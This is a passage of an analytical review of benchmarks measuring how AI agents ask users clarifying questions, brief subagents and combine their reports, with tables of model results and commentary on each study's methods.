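With the original instructions, these models solved between 87% and 100% of the MCP-Atlas tasks. Asking therefore recovered between two-fifths and two-thirds of the performance they had lost to the cuts. Most of the gain came on the outcome-critical variants, as it should, with Claude Opus 4.5 rising from 14% to 70% on them.

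A model that rarely asks may need less help. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the altered tasks without help, ten percentage points more than GPT-5.2, presumably because it inferred more from the code. But it also missed gains it could have made by asking. On the outcome-critical variants, it solved 45% without a user and 48% with one, while GPT-5.2 went from 0% to 71%.

### Do GPT models ask often or rarely?

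In HiL-Bench, the GPT models asked the fewest questions, but in LHAW, GPT-5.2 asked more often than any other model on all three benchmarks. A language model judge flagged unnecessary questions in 38% of the runs in which GPT-5.2 asked any, compared with 8% to 22% for the other models. LHAW describes GPT-5.2 as over-clarifying.

The GPT models are different versions, and OpenAI may have changed this behaviour between them. But the contradiction seems smaller when we compare how many questions the models asked. GPT-5.2 asked questions in 97% of its MCP-Atlas runs and averaged 1.73 in those runs, or about 1.7 per run overall. GPT-5.4-Pro asked nearly the same number in HiL-Bench, 1.7 or 1.8 per task. The other models asked more in HiL-Bench than in LHAW. Claude Opus went from about 0.8 questions per run in LHAW (version 4.5) to more than four in HiL-Bench (version 4.6), and Gemini Pro went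 from about 0.7 to between 2.7 and 6.6.

An agent that asks one or two questions whatever the task will look talkative when a task has one or two gaps, as in LHAW, and negligent when it has four. Whether GPT models really follow such a habit is a guess from two studies, but three differences in the designs would produce the same pattern:

- LHAW's gaps come from the instructions, while most of HiL-Bench's appear only during the work. The GPT models used the fewest tokens of any in HiL-Bench, so they may have stopped looking before the later gaps came up.
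- A failed question in HiL-Bench returns "irrelevant question", which invites the agent to rephrase and try again. LHAW's simulated user tells the agent to use its judgment, which invites it to stop.
- One study counts the runs that contain a question and the other counts questions. A model can come first on one measure and near last on the other.

The timing study, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, ran three of the same models on altered tasks from TheAgentCompany, with 100 sessions each. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. LHAW found the same order on that benchmark, but with higher rates of 87%, 79% and 32%. The prompt can't easily explain the difference, because the timing study's prompt warned that the task might lack critical information and told the models to use the tool to ask for it, which should have raised the rates. But the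 sessions covered only seven base tasks, and the choice of tasks or agent software could greatly affect the rates.

There is direct evidence that the software around a model affects how often an agent asks for clarification. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five models (two versions of GPT-5.6, two of DeepSeek V4, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses on identical tasks. Averaged over the models, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs on tasks with gaps when they used the NullClaw harness, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. The averages for the harnesses varied about twice as much as those for the models (standard deviations of 7.4 and 3.9 points), but there were only four harnesses, and NullClaw accounts for most of the spread among them. Even so, a claim such as "this model rarely asks" is safe only for the harness in which the model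 was tested.

### Raising the price of a question

An agent that follows the decision rule should drop its least useful questions first when asking has greater downsides. Pu and colleagues tested this on MCP-Atlas by adding a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions. The gain is the increase in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent met, compared with having no user to ask.

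| Note in the instructions | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|
| The user is very busy and should not be disturbed | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No note | 186 | 23.3 points |
| The user is doing other work but is available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| The user is waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

Sonnet asked more questions when the user was more available, and it added them roughly in order of usefulness. With no note about availability, it asked 62 more questions than when a note said the user was busy, and it scored 6.6 points higher. When the note said the user was waiting, it asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. The kind of gap also mattered. Sonnet asked 0.99 questions per run when the gap was outcome-critical and the user was waiting, compared with 0.22 when the gap was benign and the user was busy.

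This is better evidence for something like a cost–benefit judgment than a single asking rate would be. But the notes give instructions as well as describing the burden of a question. The first tells the model to interrupt only where it would otherwise get a fact wrong, and the last includes "Do not guess." Sonnet may have followed these instructions without weighing anything. A cleaner test would state the burden of a question, for example in minutes of the user's time, and let the model decide when to ask.

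### When the answer arrives

An answer can come too late to be useful. If the purchasing manager mentions her deadline after the agent has placed the order, the agent has to undo the order, and may not be able to. The timing study measured this effect on 84 of the altered tasks that Pu and colleagues had built. The researchers switched off the ask tool and added the missing information to the conversation themselves, in a message that began with words like "By the way". It arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps the same model needed when it had full instructions.

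The table gives pass@3 for two kinds of information on two benchmarks. "Goal" is what the agent should produce, and "input" is where it should find its data.

| Missing item | Never told | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
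| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

On MCP-Atlas, a late answer about the goal helps very little. In one task the user wants a file for spreadsheet analysis, and all the models default to JSON. If they learn early that the user wants CSV, they produce it, but by the halfway point most have written code for the wrong format. Information about inputs stays useful somewhat longer, because an agent searching a database for the right table may find it without help.

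The samples are small. The fall from 0.78 to 0.50 is a difference of five out of 18 combinations of model and task. On SWE-Bench Pro the pattern is much flatter, and answers that arrive 90% of the way through still do better than no answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* claims in its abstract that any clarification after the midpoint does worse than never asking, but its own programming results contradict this for all four kinds of information.

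In the sessions where models could decide for themselves when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked its first at 50%. The study calls this far too late for questions about the goal. That may be right, but the evidence that late answers help less comes from other benchmarks. These sessions used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where answers about the goal made no clear difference at any time because the models failed most of the tasks even with full instructions.

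Another reason to ask late is that some gaps only appear once the work has begun, though these tasks mostly exclude such gaps. When someone has cut the file format out of the instructions, a careful reader can ask about it at step one, but an agent can't yet see HiL-Bench's seven rating columns at that point. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would do well on the first kind of gap and miss most of the second. Agents probably need to settle what they are supposed to produce before they begin, and stay ready to ask again as they find new gaps.

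### Gaps that leave no hole

Huang and colleagues directly compared different kinds of gaps in instructions. They took 48 tasks, mostly command-line and office work, and wrote seven versions of each. One version gives full instructions. In each of the other six, the goal, the context or a constraint is either ambiguous or missing. They counted a run as a success only if the agent completed the task and followed the rules in the full version.

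The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing, and 19.4% when context was missing. Without the goal or context, they mostly failed to finish. When a constraint was missing, they completed 77.5% of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but broke the unstated rule so consistently that none of the 2,880 runs succeeded. In one scheduling task, for example, the altered instructions left out a ban on accessing certain material.

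Nobody answered the agents' requests in this benchmark, so Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would have helped. Wherever an agent asked, they replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the full version of the task. This raised success by 24 points when a goal was missing, so agents must have asked in at least 24% of those runs. When a constraint was missing, success rose by 3 points. All of those runs had originally failed, so the figures imply that agents asked in only about one in twenty of them.

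The estimate is generous in assuming that a single request brings back everything that was missing. Overlooking the constraint is also arguably not a failure to notice, since an agent that breaks a rule its instructions never hint at has still followed them. But the contrast between the two conditions is informative. An agent that doesn't know what to produce gets stuck, which prompts it to ask, while an agent that lacks only the constraint can work smoothly without asking. The purchasing agent's missing deadline is like the missing constraint, because the agent can draft a good order without it.

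### Which facts were worth asking for?

All of these designs count a question as good if it recovers something the researchers removed. But a person at work usually knows many things the agent doesn't, and most of them make no difference to the task. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that measures the difference such knowledge makes. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and a set of records, while a simulated operator holds facts that are true today but missing from the records. The researchers modelled the operator on 79 sessions with human participants.

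In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. The records say that vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00. To find out what that fact is worth, a solver (a program that computes the best plan) scores every plan $x$ with a loss $\ell$. The loss is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for a plan that nobody could carry out, and in between it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best. If $\theta$ is the planning problem without the fact and $\theta_h$ is the problem with it, the value of knowing the fact is

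$$\Delta_h = \min_x \max\{\ell(x; \theta),\ \ell(x; \theta_h)\}.$$

An agent that doesn't know whether the fact holds must still commit to one plan. The formula selects the plan whose worse case is least bad, and the loss that remains is the fact's value. For vehicle 1's return time, the value is 0.353. A new return time for vehicle 2 sounds just as important, but its value is 0 because the same plan is best whether or not it holds. Tang and colleagues call such a fact a twin.

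This measure uses the worst case, whereas Howard's value of information averages over probabilities. Both measures assign no value to the same facts, because if one plan is best either way, the answer is useless whatever the probabilities. In another task, which is about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so asking about the price would be pointless.

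The value of a fact also depends on what the agent already knows. The value of vehicle 1's return time falls to only 0.007 once the agent has learned all the other hidden facts. The value of a 25-minute limit on each ride instead rises, from 0 on its own to 0.141 when the agent knows the rest.

Ask2Decide also tests newer models than the other four studies do. Each model could ask questions before it submitted a plan, and in a separate run it received all the facts at the start. The loss refers to the first plan, before the model received any feedback.

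| Model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Loss, must ask | Loss, all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

GPT-6.1 Sol plans almost perfectly when it has the facts, but more than half its plans are unworkable when it has to ask for them. It also asks the most questions of the four, as GPT-5.2 did in LHAW. The instructions may encourage the questions, since they tell the agent to ask before it plans and that its first plan will be carried out.

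The twins show how well the models choose their questions. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the facts that changed the best plan and 32% to 41% of the twins. The difference for each model was between 5 and 12 percentage points. On the 17 larger tasks for which the solver could prove the best plan, this preference for facts that mattered disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task in this group but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

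Some of this reflects the benchmark's rules. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so "any other constraints?" gets no information, although a real dispatcher might well reply that vehicle 1 has to be back early today. HiL-Bench rejects broad questions too. The restriction is reasonable, since one open question could otherwise reveal everything in the registry, but it means that both benchmarks' scores understate what an agent could learn from a cooperative person. Tang and colleagues ran each model only once per task, and they describe their benchmark as unfinished.

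The twins are also hard to tell apart without calculation, because nothing in the wording shows that vehicle 1's return time matters and vehicle 2's does not. An agent could use the solver it already has to vary each return time, see whether the best plan changes, and ask about the times that change it. This ability is different from spotting a gap in the instructions and closer to the value calculation in decision theory. It would be equally useful for deciding which of a dozen suppliers' quotes a subagent should check first.

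## How well do orchestrators ask their subagents, and subagents their orchestrator?

Suppose the purchasing agent has decided to have a subagent read the dozen quotes. It still has to ask for the right information, such as delivery times as well as prices. It also has to pass on any details the subagent needs but can't see, including the six-week deadline if the subagent is meant to flag quotes that miss it. If the instructions turn out to be unclear, perhaps because two of the quotes are for a different housing, the subagent should ask the orchestrator which quotes to include instead of guessing.

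An agent could be good at making requests, writing instructions, or asking its orchestrator questions, and still be bad at another of the three. Researchers have built one benchmark for making requests and another for writing instructions. They have studied subagents that ask questions much less, and in the best-measured system, a separate model reads the messages between agents and does the asking.

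### Making the request

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 samples, 50 from each of eight tasks. The orchestrator can't use tools or answer on its own, and the researchers hide part of the task's context from it. It can only create subagents, instruct them, wait for their reports and combine what they return. Each subagent runs on one of six smaller models, such as GPT-5-mini or Claude Haiku 4.5, and the orchestrator chooses among these models based on short descriptions.

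In Batch Download, the subagents have to find about eleven files on synthetic web pages and pick the right version of each from among drafts, previews and mirror copies. In Root Cause Analysis, they use logs and other records to work out why a software system failed. In Wide Search, they fill in a table with facts from the live web. Treasure Hunt is a game on a hidden map. The remaining tasks are competition mathematics, questions about two dozen or more documents at once, peer reviews and survey articles.

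| Orchestrator | Batch Download | Root Cause Analysis | Treasure Hunt | Wide Search | Average, all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.8 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 38.7 | 50.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.5 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 31.7 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 67.1 | 7.1 | 0.8 | 35.2 | 40.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79.5 | 5.0 | 1.1 | 30.4 | 40.4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 71.4 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 40.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.9 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 29.6 | 38.6 |
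| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 50.8 | 0.0 | 8.0 | 29.9 | 35.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 19.1 | 33.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 21.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.3 | 25.2 |

Every orchestrator draws on the same pool of subagents, so the large differences between the rows come mostly from the orchestrators. On Batch Download, the same six models return 88% of what they should under GPT-5.4 and 22% under Qwen3-30B, on a measure that combines files missed and files wrongly kept. When Gao and colleagues repeated ten of the combinations of model and task five times, the scores varied by only one or two points. The best subagent model working alone averaged 24.4, less than any orchestrator. (None of the ten orchestrators is among the strongest models now available, so current ones may score higher.)

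However, the design provides little evidence about whether an orchestrator notices when it needs to delegate, because it can't do anything without delegating. It can't open the quotes, so it doesn't have to realise that it hasn't read them. In the benchmarks for asking people, by contrast, an agent can always carry on without asking, and many do.

Treasure Hunt comes closest to testing whether an orchestrator can work out what it needs to know next. The orchestrator commands a base on a nine-by-nine map and at first sees only the base's own square. It sends out fast scouts, which collect keys and open chests, and slower carriers, which bring the chests home. Their discoveries appear on a shared map, and the orchestrator repeatedly decides where to look and whom to send. Three chests are worth 100, 200 and 300 points. GPT-5.4 scored 10.3%, or about 62 points per game on average, which is less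 than the smallest chest is worth. But the map shows exactly which squares are unexplored, so the orchestrator doesn't have to notice that information is missing. And since only delivered chests count, a team that finds every chest but delivers none scores zero.

### The weakest stage

Final scores can't show where an orchestrator went wrong, so Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade each run from 0 to 100 on how the orchestrator split up the task, how it created and instructed subagents, and how it combined their results (aggregation). Aggregation got the lowest grades on average, and weaker models did especially badly at it. The drop was largest in Wide Search and in writing survey articles, where the orchestrator has to turn many partial results into one consistent product. On a sample of 50 runs per task, the model's aggregation grades correlated at 0.73 with a human annotator's,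 which is good enough to support a broad ranking of the stages.

An orchestrator earns a high grade for aggregation by waiting for the reports that matter, comparing them, resolving disagreements and changing course when the evidence contradicts its first guess. An orchestrator that does this badly has failed to synthesize information it already has. That failure is still relevant to whether asking and delegating are one skill, because the skill would have to include using the reply. An agent that ignores a subagent's report might also ignore what the manager tells it. But her reply is likely to be one line long, and using "six weeks from today" in a decision is much easier than reconciling twenty reports.

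The grades for splitting up the task and instructing subagents mostly reflect planning. The grader checks that the subtasks fit the problem and don't overlap, and that each subagent's model suits its job. An orchestrator could get excellent grades for dividing up everything in the task, even if it overlooked something the task doesn't mention. For example, if the manager's request doesn't mention delivery, a plan that sends one subagent to collect prices and another to collect minimum orders would look fine to the grader.

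### Knowing the subagents

An orchestrator also has to judge which source can answer. Gao and colleagues added notes from earlier runs to the orchestrator's context, including general workflows, practical tips, and profiles of how well each subagent model had done on each kind of task. With all three, GPT-5.4's score on Root Cause Analysis rose from 10.0 to 16.4. Across the four tasks tested, removing the profiles lowered the score by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the tips and 1.2 for the workflows.

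These differences are small, but they fit the decision theory, in which a query's value depends on who answers it. The profiles describe only subagents, so they wouldn't help with a question to the manager.

The notes from one delegation task didn't always help with another. On Wide Search, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 19.1 without notes, 23.6 with notes from earlier Wide Search runs, 15.1 with notes from survey writing, and 11.4 with notes from the multi-document questions. Survey writing improved with notes from any of the four tasks. These results cover one model on two tasks, and notes in a context window are a much weaker intervention than training. But if advice about delegating one kind of work can make an orchestrator worse at delegating another, we shouldn't assume that practice in delegating makes an agent better at asking people.

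### What the subagent has to be told

Even a well-chosen request can fail if the subagent doesn't get the context it needs. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 33 models provide that context in 110 scenarios from software engineering, medicine, law and other fields. Each scenario describes a team of two to six subagents with different roles and lists seven to thirteen fragments of information in random order. The model has to decide which roles need which fragments.

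In one scenario, five agents solve mathematical optimisation problems. A theorist writes an analysis, a coder writes a solver, a separate reviewer checks each one's work, and a dispatcher runs the process. Only the theorist's reviewer should be told to check the analysis against the original problem. Every agent except the dispatcher, who receives the reports, should be told to report difficulties at the end of each turn. One fragment in each scenario is a distractor, such as advice on formatting prompts, which may help the model write the instructions but is useless to every subagent.

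The model does each scenario in two separate tests. In one it lists the fragments for each role, and in the other it writes the instructions. It passes only if every role gets everything it needs and nothing else. To score the written instructions, a program looks for phrases distinctive of each fragment. It counts a needed fragment as present if at least 70% of its phrases appear, and an unneeded fragment as leaked if at least 30% do. The program agreed with human annotators on 712 of 716 test cases.

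| Model | Pass rate, listing | Pass rate, writing | Needed fragments included, listing | Needed fragments included, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 96.2% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 43.6% | 41.8% | 95.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.4% | 45.0% | 96.3% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 95.6% | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 35.0% | 16.4% | 94.4% | 57.6% |
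| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 63.8% | 63.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 10.0% | 95.3% | 94.2% |

Averaged over both formats, the 33 models passed 17.2% of the time, and the best of them, GPT-5.5, passed 62.0%. Sun and colleagues take Opus 4.8's low score as a sign that writing instructions for subagents is a different capability from coding, since the model codes well. But the pass rates exaggerate Opus 4.8's weakness. It included nearly as many of the needed fragments as GPT-5.5, and failed more often partly because it gave the distractor to roles that didn't need it. When listing, it did this about 73 times per 100 scenarios, compared with two for GPT-5.5.

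The last two columns matter more than the pass rates for the question of what a subagent lacks. When they list fragments, the strongest models leave out about one needed item in twenty, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaves out more than a third. Claude Sonnet 5 drops from 94% when listing to 58% when writing, so it seems able to identify what each role needs but then fails to pass it on. It may also have summarised the fragments in its own words, which the program can count as an omission.

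Models have particular trouble with background that several roles share. Sun and colleagues found that, on average across 27 of the models, this background was left out for 12% to 39% of the workers who needed it, depending on the structure of the team, and for 17% to 45% of the reviewers. In the supplier task, an orchestrator might give the six-week deadline to the subagent that chooses a supplier but forget to give it to the one that checks the choice. The checker would then approve a supplier that takes ten weeks, and nothing in its own instructions would look incomplete.

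The answer key is open to dispute, because Sun and colleagues decided among themselves what each role needs and didn't measure whether outside annotators would agree. Some teams, for example, would want a worker to see the criteria that its reviewer will apply. One worked example raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate by 80 percentage points on the simplest scenarios, which have two roles, so its failures there may have come more from not knowing the benchmark's convention than from being unable to follow it. The example made little or no difference when the team had five roles, and two other small models never passed even with it. Asking the small models to first write out what each subagent needs, and why, didn't raise their pass rates either.

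This benchmark puts all the necessary information in the orchestrator's context, so it tests whether the orchestrator recognises what a subagent would be missing, rather than whether it notices gaps in its own knowledge. Asking a person well depends partly on the same skill. The manager hasn't seen the table of quotes, so "Is ten weeks acceptable?" is a poor question unless the agent adds that the four-week supplier costs more.

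Models that are good at making requests aren't obviously good at writing instructions, either. Of the five models tested on both benchmarks, GPT-5.4 did best in SwarmBench and third best in PerspectiveGap, while Kimi K2.5 did worst in SwarmBench and second best in PerspectiveGap. Five models are far too few to establish anything, and GPT-5.4 would lead on both if we counted only its listing of fragments. But "delegation" may itself be several skills, which would complicate any comparison with [clarification scores](#).

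### Asking back

When a brief leaves out the deadline, the subagent can still catch the omission. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents MAST, a catalogue of failures that includes "fail to ask for clarification", where an agent proceeds on unclear or incomplete information that it could have asked another agent about. Like a low score in HiL-Bench, the label alone doesn't show whether the agent overlooked the gap or saw it and guessed.

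Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) annotated the handoff errors in 824 logs of agents working together and sorted them into four types. The table gives the share of each type in those logs and in later benchmark runs, and how often a single question settled the problem, meaning that the handoff needed no further question. The examples come from the supplier task.

| Type of error | Example | Share in logs | Share in benchmark runs | Settled by one question |
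|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data gap | "Delivery: 10", with no unit | 29.1% | 36.8% | 82.5% |
| Referential drift | "The first supplier" means first in the folder to one agent and cheapest to another | 27.3% | 20.7% | 58.3% |
| Signal corruption | A subagent misreads 4 weeks as 14 | 36.8% | 30.9% | 75.4% |
| Capability gap | An agent that can only read files has to judge whether a supplier is solvent | 6.8% | 11.6% | 49.5% |

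Only a data gap is clearly a case of missing information. Referential drift resembles the ambiguous requests in the benchmarks for asking people. In signal corruption, the message is complete but wrong, so an agent has to doubt what it was told to catch the error. Being good at spotting omissions would help little with that.

Lin and colleagues then built AgentAsk, a small model that reads every message from one agent to another and can interrupt with a question. At each handoff $t$ it sees a state $x_t$, which contains the original query, the sender, the receiver, the message and some recent history. It decides whether to ask ($z_t$ is 1 or 0), whom to ask ($\tilde{v}_t$, either the sender or the receiver), and what to write ($q_t$). The probability of an action $a_t = (z_t, \tilde{v}_t, q_t)$ is

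$$\pi(a_t \mid x_t) = \pi(z_t \mid x_t)\,\big[\pi(\tilde{v}_t \mid x_t)\,\pi(q_t \mid x_t)\big]^{z_t}.$$

The exponent means that the addressee and the wording matter only if the module asks. The type of error guides whether to ask, whom to ask and how to word the message. If a delivery time has no unit, the module should ask the sender which unit it used. If a task is beyond the receiver's abilities, the module should suggest that a different agent take over.

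The module first learned to copy a stronger model's decisions on logged messages, then trained on rewards. A question receives a reward if it settles the problem and an equal penalty if another question has to follow. Asking repeatedly within a short window adds a further penalty. Silence is neither rewarded nor penalized at that step, whether or not the message contained an error, so the final score for the whole task is the main thing that discourages the module from staying quiet when it should ask. This balance would be questionable for an agent that talks to a manager, since agents that ask people too little are already common.

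### What the questions gained

Lin and colleagues added the module to four existing multi-agent frameworks and tested them on five benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. The agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the module on Qwen3-4B, which is smaller than most models used as agents. Average accuracy rose by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the framework. When GPT-5 replaced the module, it rose by 4.4 to 4.7 points.

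On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the smaller module added 8% to the running time of one framework and about 5% to its cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%. Across the fifteen combinations of framework and benchmark with detailed figures, the module's extra cost always stayed below 10%, but it slowed the system by more than 10% in five of them, and by 19% in the worst case. AgentAsk's abstract says that both extra time and extra cost stay below 10%. It also reports gains of up to 4.69%, but that figure is the average gain with GPT-5 in one framework.

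Lin and colleagues also tried GPT-4o-mini as the clarifier, so that the same model asked the questions and did the work. The gain averaged only about one point across the three frameworks for which they report it. Perhaps the clarifier missed the same problems as the working agents, or perhaps GPT-4o-mini is bad at clarifying without training. The trained 4B model did much better, so general ability can't fully explain the small gain, although that model may also have learned these frameworks' typical mistakes during training.

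Some of the paper's figures may be unreliable. A version of the module trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, has the same scores to two decimal places as the frameworks without any module in all 20 combinations. Either that version never asked a question and every run came out identical, or the table repeats the baseline by mistake.

The gains on these benchmarks also don't show whether AgentAsk can detect when the whole team lacks information, such as a delivery deadline that nobody gave the agents. A school mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so if a later agent lacks a number, an earlier agent has dropped it and some agent in the system can restore it.

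A developer who adds such a module gets a team that asks for clarification, but the working agents don't do the noticing themselves and may be as bad at it as before. Researchers could test subagents more directly with PerspectiveGap's faulty briefs. They could give a subagent a brief that leaves out the shared background, let it send one message to the orchestrator, and see whether it asks for what is missing. Sun and colleagues scored the briefs without running any subagents on them.

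### When the other agents don't know either

Agents can also consult each other without a brief from an orchestrator. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates among three to seven agents. The agents usually answer a question separately, then read each other's answers and reasons and revise their own for up to five rounds. The team ran 7,300 such tasks and built a taxonomy of communication failures from 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer.

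The taxonomy's six broad categories cover reasoning, communication, consensus, error recovery, coordination, and the use of tools and evidence. A debate can have several labels. Recovery failures appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates and consensus failures in 83.4%. Agents often agreed too soon or kept a wrong interpretation of the question after another agent had corrected it.

Some of this would be expected in any failed debate, so Pitre and colleagues also examined 500 successful ones. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the debates in each group. Persistent wrong interpretations appeared in 8% of the successful debates and 60% of the failed ones, and premature consensus in 20% and 71%. The labelling procedures differed somewhat between the groups, but that probably doesn't explain such large gaps. As in SwarmBench, the agents had trouble using information that another agent had supplied.

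In the experiments on team design, giving agents access to evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require facts from several documents. Increasing the team from three agents to seven produced no significant improvement; more agents don't help if none of them has the relevant document.

Some debates also had a supervisor that could ask the agents clarifying or follow-up questions and then decide the answer. The supervisor made the agents switch back and forth between answers less often, but didn't reduce failures overall. Its questions could change how the agents discussed their evidence, but couldn't produce evidence that none of them had.

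One label in the taxonomy is unusually useful for separating noticing a gap in information from acting on it. It applies when an agent answers "unknown" and the debate doesn't recover. This happened in 37.3% of failed debates with seven agents and 20.9% of the other failed debates. In a separate sample, Pitre and colleagues used a stricter definition, which also required the agent to later abstain again or adopt another agent's answer without engaging with the evidence for it. They found this pattern in 92 of 299 debates. In these cases, the agent reported that it lacked the answer but still didn't get the information it needed. But the pattern was about as common in debates that ended correctly as in those that didn't, because an agent that copies another's answer without checking it will sometimes copy the right one.

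## Does skill at one predict skill at the other?

If asking a person and querying a subagent draw on one skill, models that do well at one should tend to do well at the other, even after we allow for some models being better at almost everything. No model appears in both HiL-Bench, where agents ask a simulated person questions, and SwarmBench, where they direct subagents, so the nearest comparison between the two uses different models from the same companies.

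| Company | Model in HiL-Bench | Ask-F1, database | Ask-F1, programming | Model in SwarmBench | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.0% | 28.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.7% | 41.6% | Gemini 3 Flash | 38.6 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-Pro | 28.7% | 37.9% | GPT-5.4 | 50.5 |

Claude is far ahead of GPT at asking about databases, behind it at asking about code, and behind it as an orchestrator. (Irrelevant questions pulled its programming score down, but it still solved more of those tasks than GPT-5.4-Pro.)

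Three companies are too few to show whether the two skills are separate. They can be ranked in only six orders, so even a perfect match between two rankings would turn up by chance one time in six. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two orders match and −1 if one reverses the other, is −0.5 between asking about databases and orchestrating, which could suggest that asking and delegating are separate skills. But it is also −0.5 between asking about databases and asking about code, so by this measure asking people questions isn't one skill either.

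The SwarmBench average also depends on which tasks Gao and colleagues chose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 81 to 77 on peer reviews and by 59 to 48 on survey articles, so it might have come first if the benchmark had included more writing tasks.

One model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, appears in both HiL-Bench and PerspectiveGap, which tests how well models brief their subagents. Of the four models in HiL-Bench, it resolved the largest share of programming blockers, but its briefs to subagents left out far more of the necessary information than the strongest models' briefs did. We'd expect this if the skills were separate, but the evidence comes from a single model, and briefing a subagent is a different task from recognising that one is needed.

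Correlations from larger samples can also mislead. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for users of coding agents, cites a correlation of 0.32 from the ClarEval benchmark as proof that coding and clarifying are distinct capabilities. But that correlation is between single-turn and multi-turn performance, which isn't obviously the same as a correlation between coding and clarifying.

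A better test would give a dozen or more models the same jobs, with the missing fact sometimes in files that only a subagent can open and sometimes known only to a simulated manager. It would also measure each model's score when nothing is missing. Otherwise the two skills would seem related even if they weren't, because strong models would score well on both kinds of task and weak models badly.

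### Searching without asking

An older benchmark, *INTERACTCOMP* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), at least combines searching and asking in the same task. Each of its 210 questions fits both an obscure answer and a famous one. One describes a team sport in which players take turns hitting a projectile that can travel at over 100 miles an hour, while the other side spreads out to intercept it. The answer is Hornussen, in which players whip a puck into the air with a long rod and defenders swing wooden boards at it, but the description also sounds like baseball. Only the simulated user has the details about the puck and the boards.

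The agent can search the web, ask the user a question, or answer, and has at most ten actions. The user replies only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The table gives accuracy for the eight models that Deng and colleagues also tested without the option to ask and with the hidden details supplied.

| Model | Share of rounds spent asking | Search only | Search and ask | Details supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
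| GPT-5 | 31% | 9.5% | 13.7% | 67.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 15% | 8.8% | 10.0% | 71.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11% | 7.3% | 10.3% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 7.3% | 7.5% | 59.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 7.8% | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| Kimi K2 | 6% | 7.5% | 6.5% | 53.4% |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.3% | 6.7% | 7.1% | 64.8% |

Letting models ask questions raised accuracy by about four points at most, although giving them the hidden details would have raised it by 33 to 63. Across all 17 models in the main test, the correlation between asking more and answering correctly is only about 0.24. It is low mostly because of GPT-4o-mini, which asked in 74% of its rounds but got only 7% of the answers right. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.62.

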